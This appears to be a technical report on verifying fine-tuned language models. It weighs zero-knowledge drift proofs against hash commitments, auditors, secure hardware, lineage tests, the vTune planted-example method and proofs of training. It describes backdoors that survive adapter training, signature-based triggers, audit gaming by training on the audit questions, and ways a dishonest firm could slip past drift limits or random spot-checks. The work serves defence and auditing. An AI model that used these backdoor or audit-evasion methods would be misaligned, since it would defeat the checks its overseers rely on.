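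The bigger gap is that a drift proof doesn't check the base model itself. It only compares the fine-tuned model with the base, so a backdoor that was already in the base adds no drift and passes. A tight limit may even help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in a paper on defending adapters, found that backdoors planted in a base model survive adapter training better than they survive full fine-tuning.

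In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that, in theory, a user can remove a backdoor's effect for some kinds of task without first detecting the backdoor. Roughly, the user works out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other, randomised questions, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model. This requires a task with suitable mathematical structure, which open-ended conversation lacks.

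### What a limit does rule out

A norm limit still rules out replacement by an unrelated model. Two unrelated matrices of norm 82 are about 116 apart, while the limits in this report's examples are between 0.05 and 13. The bank can therefore be sure that the model descends from one that many people have tested. The weaknesses they found, such as poor arithmetic or a tendency to invent sources, are a sensible starting point for the bank's own tests, though the fine-tuned model may have different ones.

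Freezing layers gives a stronger guarantee, and is a rare case in which a limit on weights leads to an exact statement about part of the model's behaviour. Suppose the policy freezes the token embeddings and the first 20 layers. For any given text, the activations leaving layer 20 are the same as the base model's, apart from rounding differences between machines. If the bank has a detector that reads those activations to spot attempted fraud, it works on the fine-tuned model exactly as it did on the base. Freezing the early layers does not limit what the later layers do with the activations.

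### Testing the committed model

For everything else, the bank needs to test the model's behaviour with questions the provider hasn't seen before training. Luck and colleagues got a model to score over 99% on an audit, despite under 30% accuracy on fresh data, because the provider had seen the questions first. They mostly attacked decision trees, which classify data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Their provider adds the audit examples to its training data with the right labels, then surrounds each one with similar examples that have wrong labels. The trained model is then right on the audit examples and wrong on nearly everything else.

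A zero-knowledge proof of honest training wouldn't catch this, because the provider does train the model on the data it committed to. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help either, because the provider can add more copies of the audit examples until standard statistical tests find no difference. Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They report only preliminary experiments with neural networks, but training language models on the answers to public benchmarks is a familiar version of the same problem.

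Their remedy is to have the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws the test examples. The examples are then independent of the model, and ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$, draws $n$ examples, and accepts a measured error of up to $t + \delta$. The chance of accepting a model whose true error is above $t + 2\delta$ is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

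and the same bound holds for rejecting a model that meets the target. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. If the target is 5%, a model that passes therefore has a true error of at most 9%, almost certainly. The auditor needs fresh examples every time, since the provider can train the next version on any that it has seen.

The zkLLMPoT system by Liang and colleagues follows this order for language models:

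1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results are acceptable.
2. The firm commits to its weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them.
4. The firm runs the committed model on them and proves the result in zero knowledge.

The auditor can measure how well the model predicts a text, its accuracy on labelled questions, or the difference in its performance between two groups of people. For safety, the auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to a refusal after a harmful request. If the base model is public, the auditor can compute the same measure for it and use the result to set an acceptable range. The range has to allow for the side effects of legitimate fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on specialist text raised a model's average prediction loss on its original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

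The one-off commitment is the same one a drift proof needs. Once that is made, a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the proof is 17 to 20 MiB. Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, takes more than half of the proving time. These figures are sums of separate benchmarks for each operation, run on artificial data, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

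A thorough audit might need a separate proof for each of 10,000 examples. At the speeds above, that would take one A100 five to seven days for a model of this size, and 15 days for a model with 13 billion weights, at 131 seconds per proof. A hundred GPUs would finish the larger job in under four hours. A bank's main supplier could afford that, but not for every small update.

### Can a drift limit make a test stronger?

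A very tight limit can make even a known test set useful. Suppose the two sides fix the policy before anybody draws the test set, and the policy leaves the firm $b$ bits of choice. At most $2^b$ different models then comply. For any one of them, the chance that its accuracy on $n$ random examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than δ is at most $e^{-2n\delta^2}$. The chance that this happens for any compliant model is therefore at most

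$$2^b e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

The firm can only end up with one of these models, however it trains. If it chooses 13 numbers of 16 bits each, as in the experiment by Morris and colleagues, $b$ is 208. With 10,000 examples, there is then at most a 0.1% chance that the measured accuracy is more than 8.7 percentage points too high, even if the firm saw every example before training. The policy would name 13 public patterns of change and let the firm choose only their strengths, and a random-point check would make compliance easy to prove.

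The benefit disappears quickly as the limit loosens. For 100 changed weights, each with a 24-bit position and a 16-bit value, $b$ is 4,000 and the possible gap grows to 37 points. A rank-8 adapter on a single matrix has about a million bits, so keeping the gap to 8.7 points would take 48 million examples. Morris and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance. For most firms, fresh examples will be more practical than a limit tight enough to help.

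Neither method is likely to find a rare trigger. If a phrase that sets off a backdoor occurs in one prompt in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 fresh prompts will contain it. A trigger based on a digital signature would practically never occur by chance. The bank may do better to control what reaches the model, for example by having another program reword customers' messages first. This would destroy a trigger that depends on exact characters, but not one that depends on the meaning of the message.

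## Where would auditors and customers use such a proof, and when does something else serve better?

A drift proof is worth making only if the verifier distrusts the firm, isn't allowed to see the weights, and cares how far they moved from the base model. The bank that buys a private version of an open model meets all three conditions, but most other customers and auditors don't. A customer of a fine-tuning service usually wants evidence that training took place, a regulator can often demand the weights, and the buyer of an adapter mainly wants to know whether it works.

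### When somebody may see both sets of weights

An auditor who holds the base model and the fine-tuned model can subtract one from the other. For a model of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, the two files take 28 GB. One pass over them gives the exact norm of every block's drift and the exact number of changed weights, and finding the ranks takes somewhat longer. The result has no slack factor and doesn't depend on an elliptic curve. The auditor can also run other tests on the same files, such as a search for backdoors.

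The bank and the firm could instead agree on an outside expert as the auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement, measures the drift and reports only whether it meets the policy. The expert should also sign the firm's commitment, so that the bank knows which weights the report covers. The bank has to trust the expert to report honestly, and the firm has to trust the expert not to leak its weights. A drift proof makes sense if they can't find anyone they both trust that much.

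Secure hardware is another substitute. A program running inside it could load both models, subtract them, and sign the result together with a hash of the weights, without anyone seeing the weights. The program can check any drift class and takes little longer than the subtraction alone. The bank has to trust the chip maker instead of an expert. A bank may accept that, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a serious weakness for agreements between countries.

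The reason to choose a zero-knowledge proof of drift is secrecy, and its small size is a weaker argument. Shang and colleagues compare their 1.7 MB certificate for GPT-2 with 216 MB for the raw difference between the models, but 216 MB takes only about 17 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. The rank-8 adapters for the model's 48 attention matrices contain about 590,000 numbers, or 1.2 MB at 16 bits each. If these were the only change, the firm could send them in less space than the certificate takes.

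### A customer of a fine-tuning service

Suppose a clinic sends its training examples to a company that fine-tunes a closed model and lets the clinic use the result but not see its weights. The clinic worries that the company skipped the training to save money. A drift proof can't help, because an unchanged model has zero drift and meets every limit. Requiring a minimum drift wouldn't help much either, since the company could meet it by adding random noise to the weights.

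Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *vTune*, propose a test that fits this case much better:

1. The customer picks a trigger phrase and an unlikely "signature" phrase.
2. It copies some of its training examples, adds the trigger to the end of each question, and puts the signature at the start of each answer.
3. It mixes these planted examples, usually 0.5% of the total, into the data it sends.
4. After the training, it asks the model about ten questions that contain the trigger and counts how often the signature appears.

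A model that was not trained on the planted examples is very unlikely to produce the signature. In the experiments, the probability of passing by chance was mostly around $10^{-40}$. The test adds about 1% to the training work and needs no access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the signature appeared every time.

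That tiny probability applies to a company that didn't train on the planted examples, so passing the test doesn't show that a company used all the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with 50 planted examples among 10,000, a company would have to train on about 35% of the data for even a 1% chance of passing. They assume the company must include half of the planted examples, because the customer requires half of them to work. But all the planted examples share one trigger and one signature, and in another of their experiments, the model learned the response to all of them from just five. A company that trains on a random fifth of the data has a 98% chance of including at least five.

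The customer could make such shortcuts harder by using ten triggers with five examples each. A company that used a fifth of the data would then include all five examples for any one trigger only 0.03% of the time. In the experiments, one or two examples were too few for the model to learn a trigger. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for three or four, but even if three were enough, the model would learn each trigger only about 6% of the time.

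vTune can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning or confirm the number of passes over the data. If the clinic has paid for full fine-tuning, it needs a different method. Its success also supports the earlier finding that backdoors fit into ordinary adapters. The open models in these experiments learned their triggers through rank-32 LoRA, so they would all have passed a rank limit of 32.

A drift proof would be useful to the clinic if it has already tested the company's standard model and wants evidence that its own version is a small modification of that model. But the company owns the standard model too, and could invent a base that suits the proof. To rule this out, the company would have to publish a commitment to the standard model before the clinic's order, and prove that the answers in the clinic's tests came from the committed weights.

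### A private version of an open model

The bank's case avoids this problem because anyone can download the base model, so only the drift from it is secret. The bank distrusts the firm, but a certificate gives it evidence that the firm's model derives from one it can study, without having to trust an expert or a chip maker. The bank still needs proof that the certified model is the one being served, and it needs to run new behavioural tests.

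A much simpler tool is enough if the bank has tested one version and only wants to know whether the firm still uses it. The firm can show that the commitment hasn't changed. An ordinary hash is 32 bytes long and takes seconds to compute. But as Shang and colleagues point out, a hash can't show whether a change was a rank-8 update or something else. A drift proof becomes useful when the firm releases a new version every few weeks and the bank has to decide how thoroughly to retest each one.

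Even then, small drift is better evidence against mistakes than against sabotage. If an engineer uploads the wrong model or trains with a learning rate ten times too high, the drift will probably exceed a tight norm limit. But a dishonest firm can sabotage the model and stay within the limit, so the bank shouldn't skip the behavioural tests just because a new certificate has arrived.

### When the firm won't cooperate

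Only someone who holds the weights can make a drift proof. A firm that copied a model in breach of its licence and denies doing so has no reason to prove how close the two models are. Its refusal isn't evidence of copying, because a firm with an unrelated model couldn't produce the proof.

Statistical tests of lineage, which estimate whether one model descends from another, suit this case better. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test of the weights themselves, based on a pattern that training leaves in six families of language models. Independently trained models share part of this pattern, so the test separates the shared part from the part specific to one model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) instead checks whether the changes in a model's weights match the changes in the knowledge it encodes. This method also works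 on image classifiers and image generators.

Sometimes an investigator can query a suspected copy but can't access its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method for this case that needs no help from the provider. However, the investigator must already have a list of tasks that includes every task used for fine-tuning anywhere in the family tree, which is a strong assumption for a secret commercial model.

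These methods give statistical evidence that one model descends from another, but they don't guarantee that the drift is below some limit. Descent is what matters in a licence dispute, but evidence of descent alone would not be enough for the bank, because a model can descend from a well-tested base and still have changed almost completely.

### A regulator who approved the base model

Suppose a regulator has approved a model and the firm wants to release an update that it says is minor. The regulator wants to check that claim. If the law lets the regulator inspect the weights, it can subtract the old weights from the new ones, and no proof is needed. A drift proof helps if the regulator has no such power, or doesn't want to store valuable weights that could be stolen. It could also help a foreign regulator if the firm is unwilling to send it the weights.

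A regulator mostly wants to know whether a model's approval still makes sense, and weight distance is a poor guide to that. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) discusses models that keep learning while in use. Guidance on model risk management assumes that a model stays fixed after validation, so the approval of a model that keeps learning soon goes out of date. Nagaraj rejects weight distance as the main measure and proposes recording changes in the model's answers instead.

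For each update, the proposed record contains a hash of the model, a timestamp, and a measure of how much the answers changed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities of each answer, added up over a fixed set of test inputs. If the probability of "yes" to a yes-or-no question rises from 50% to 60%, the divergence is 0.02, and if it rises to 90%, the divergence is 0.51. Each hash also covers the previous one, so the firm can't rewrite an old entry without changing every later hash.

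This measure is closer to what the regulator needs, but the firm also holds the test inputs, so the regulator should add fresh ones, as in any behavioural audit. The regulator should also compare the current model directly with the approved one. Nagaraj notes that the sum of the step-by-step divergences isn't a distance, so a model that changed and then changed back would have a large total.

A drift proof can support such a record when the approval depended on a particular part of the model, such as the early layers that feed a safety detector. The firm can then attach a frozen-layer proof for that part to every entry.

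### A marketplace for adapters

In a marketplace for adapters, the buyer worries that an adapter may be useless or harmful, and the seller worries that the buyer will copy it without paying. A drift proof adds little here, because the file's dimensions already limit the adapter's rank, and the adapter is secret only until the sale, so the buyer can calculate its norm after delivery.

Before paying, the buyer would learn more from a proof of how well the committed adapter performs on test questions the seller hasn't seen. On delivery, the buyer checks that the file opens the same commitment. If the seller keeps the adapter and sells only its use, the buyer needs proofs of inference instead.

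The marketplace operator can usually see every adapter, so it can measure drift directly. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a test of whether this helps find backdoors that make a model misuse its software tools. The test compared the distribution of values in each weight matrix with the distribution in the base model. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the backdoored version had moved further from the base than a clean version trained with the same recipe on the same data minus the poisoned half. The difference remained when both versions had trained for the same number of steps.

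This result is hard to use in practice because the operator rarely has the seller's data, let alone a clean copy of it, so it can't train the clean version for comparison. As *SilentCall* puts it, "movement alone means nothing". The statistic also ignores where each value sits in the matrix, so swapping two weights leaves it unchanged. Anyone setting an upper limit on drift would face the same difficulty as the operator, because they must first know how far an honest adapter of that kind would move.

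### Proving how a model was made

All of these uses of drift proofs concern the finished weights. If a customer cares about the training data or method, the firm can try to prove how it fine-tuned the model. Such a proof of training can show which data went into the model, which a drift proof can't. But it takes far more computation, and the firm has to plan for it before training begins, whereas it can make a drift proof for any model it already has.

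*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their zkLoRA paper, describes a method for proving each step of LoRA training in zero knowledge. The firm commits to the base weights, the adapter's starting values and the training data. For every step, it then proves that it ran the model on the data, computed the gradients and updated the adapter correctly. Liao and colleagues tested the method on six models of 3 to 13 billion weights, using one A100 GPU and one training example per step.

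| Cost | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one step | 122 s | 249 s |
| Checking one step | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Making the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

Liao and colleagues describe their method as about 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. For their smallest model, an ordinary step took 0.89 seconds and proving it took about 137 times as long. Proving a run with 10,000 examples would take 14 days for that model and 29 days for OPT, and checking the separate proofs would take 5 to 10 hours. The estimate for a norm limit on a 7-billion-weight model was half an hour to an hour, regardless of the number of training steps.

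In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer also proves that it picked its batches from the committed data by the agreed rule, and combines the proofs of all the steps into one. Proving a step took 16.8 seconds for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, on a server with up to four GPUs. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in 181 milliseconds.

At that speed, proving one pass over the main experiment's 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, would take about 15 hours. That is over 400 times as fast per example as VeriLoRA on its smallest model, a difference too large for the extra GPUs to explain. The base model might be much smaller, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* doesn't name it or give its size, so readers can't tell whether the system would be practical for a model like the bank's.

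The published rule for accepting a step is also worryingly loose. It allows an error in every updated weight to cover rounding and approximations, and the default allowance for approximating softmax alone is 0.003. LoRA training commonly uses a learning rate of 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the optimizer moves each weight by roughly that amount per step. Taken literally, the rule would let a dishonest trainer push each adapter weight 15 to 30 times as far as an honest step would, in any direction, at every step. The software rejected runs with deliberately altered optimizer settings, so it may be stricter than the published rule. If it isn't, a norm limit on the finished adapter would help by capping the total effect of these errors.

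The system can also enforce quotas, such as at most 600 medical examples per pass over the data, without revealing the examples. But the trainer supplies the labels, and a medical example labelled as general text wouldn't count towards the quota. An auditor would have to check the labels separately.

Neither kind of proof is a substitute for testing the model. Training on insecure code has produced emergent misalignment, and every step of that training could have been proved correct. A proof of rank-8 LoRA training shows that the change to each weight matrix has rank at most 8, but it doesn't usefully limit the norm of that change, since a long run can move the weights far from the base.

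### Verifying the base model's own training

A drift proof doesn't cover what went into the base model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to verify the training of the largest models from the beginning. The developer would commit in advance to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while separate devices recorded the traffic between its machines. The auditor would choose some steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove in zero knowledge that the results match.

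The proposed proof would check the GPUs' actual floating-point calculations. This avoids a weakness of the systems described above, which prove a version of the training in finite-field arithmetic. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an extra cost of 2% to 10%, or \$2–10 million on a \$100 million run. Most of that comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

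These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and random checks can miss tampering. If a run has a million steps and the auditor checks 1,000, the auditor has a 99.9% chance of missing a single altered step, which is enough to insert any change into the weights. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning after the initial training, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Even so, the design would give the bank better evidence about a base model than it has now.

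### What two existing rules ask for

Rules on modified models rarely depend on how far the weights moved. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes its provider, with legal duties of its own. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds apply instead.

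Most fine-tuning falls far below this limit. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the limit is a third of that, $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10,000 examples of 2,048 tokens takes about $10^{18}$ operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the limit.

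A drift limit can't replace a compute threshold, because the distance the weights move doesn't show how much computation was used. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computation and move the weights by only 0.1% of their norm, while overwriting a matrix with random numbers can move them far with almost none. A proof of training works better for this purpose, since an auditor can count the operations in the proved steps, though not those in failed attempts that the firm left out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see compute thresholds as the most immediate use for their system, because the EU currently relies on developers to report their own figures.

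The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what their effects might be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

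A drift limit could be part of the description of the changes. For example, a manufacturer could promise to retrain only the last layer of an image classifier when it adapts the device to a new type of scanner. The limit couldn't replace the required performance tests. The FDA can receive confidential information from the manufacturer, so it wouldn't need the proof to be zero-knowledge. A hospital that buys the device might need that, because it has no right to see the weights.

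### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it establishes | What the verifier learns about secret weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | the file is the same as before | almost nothing, though it can check guesses | seconds |
| Auditor with both files | the exact drift, and anything else the auditor tests | everything, but only the auditor | minutes of computing, plus the auditor's fee |
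| Secure hardware | the exact drift | only the signed result | minutes, on a suitable chip |
| Lineage test | probable descent from a known model | nothing new, as the tester uses existing access | depends on the test; no help from the firm |
| Planted examples (vTune) | the model trained on at least some of the customer's data | nothing beyond its answers | about 1% more training and ten questions |
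| Proof of LoRA training (VeriLoRA) | the firm carried out each training step correctly | nothing beyond the claim | 2–4 minutes of proving per example |
| Drift proof | the committed weights are within an agreed distance of the base | nothing beyond the claim, if properly masked | perhaps an hour for 7 billion weights; far less for a separate adapter |

The methods can also be combined. A bank could ask for a drift proof to confirm the base model and a test on fresh questions to check the behaviour. A clinic could use planted examples to confirm that training took place and ask an expert to measure the drift. A proof of every training step is probably worth the effort only when the main concern is where the data came from, as with licensed texts or patient records.

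### Use so far

The published evidence for drift proofs comes from prototypes. Shang and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-2 with a simulated polynomial commitment and report no trial with a real customer or auditor. Some alternatives have come closer to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues ran vTune on a commercial service, and Liao and colleagues tested real cryptography on models with up to 13 billion weights and published their code.

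Shang and colleagues list several tasks for future work, including standard policies for common fine-tuning methods and support for updates that mix number formats. Without standard policies, every customer would have to negotiate its own limits. Negotiating them requires measurements of honest fine-tuning runs, which few customers could make themselves.
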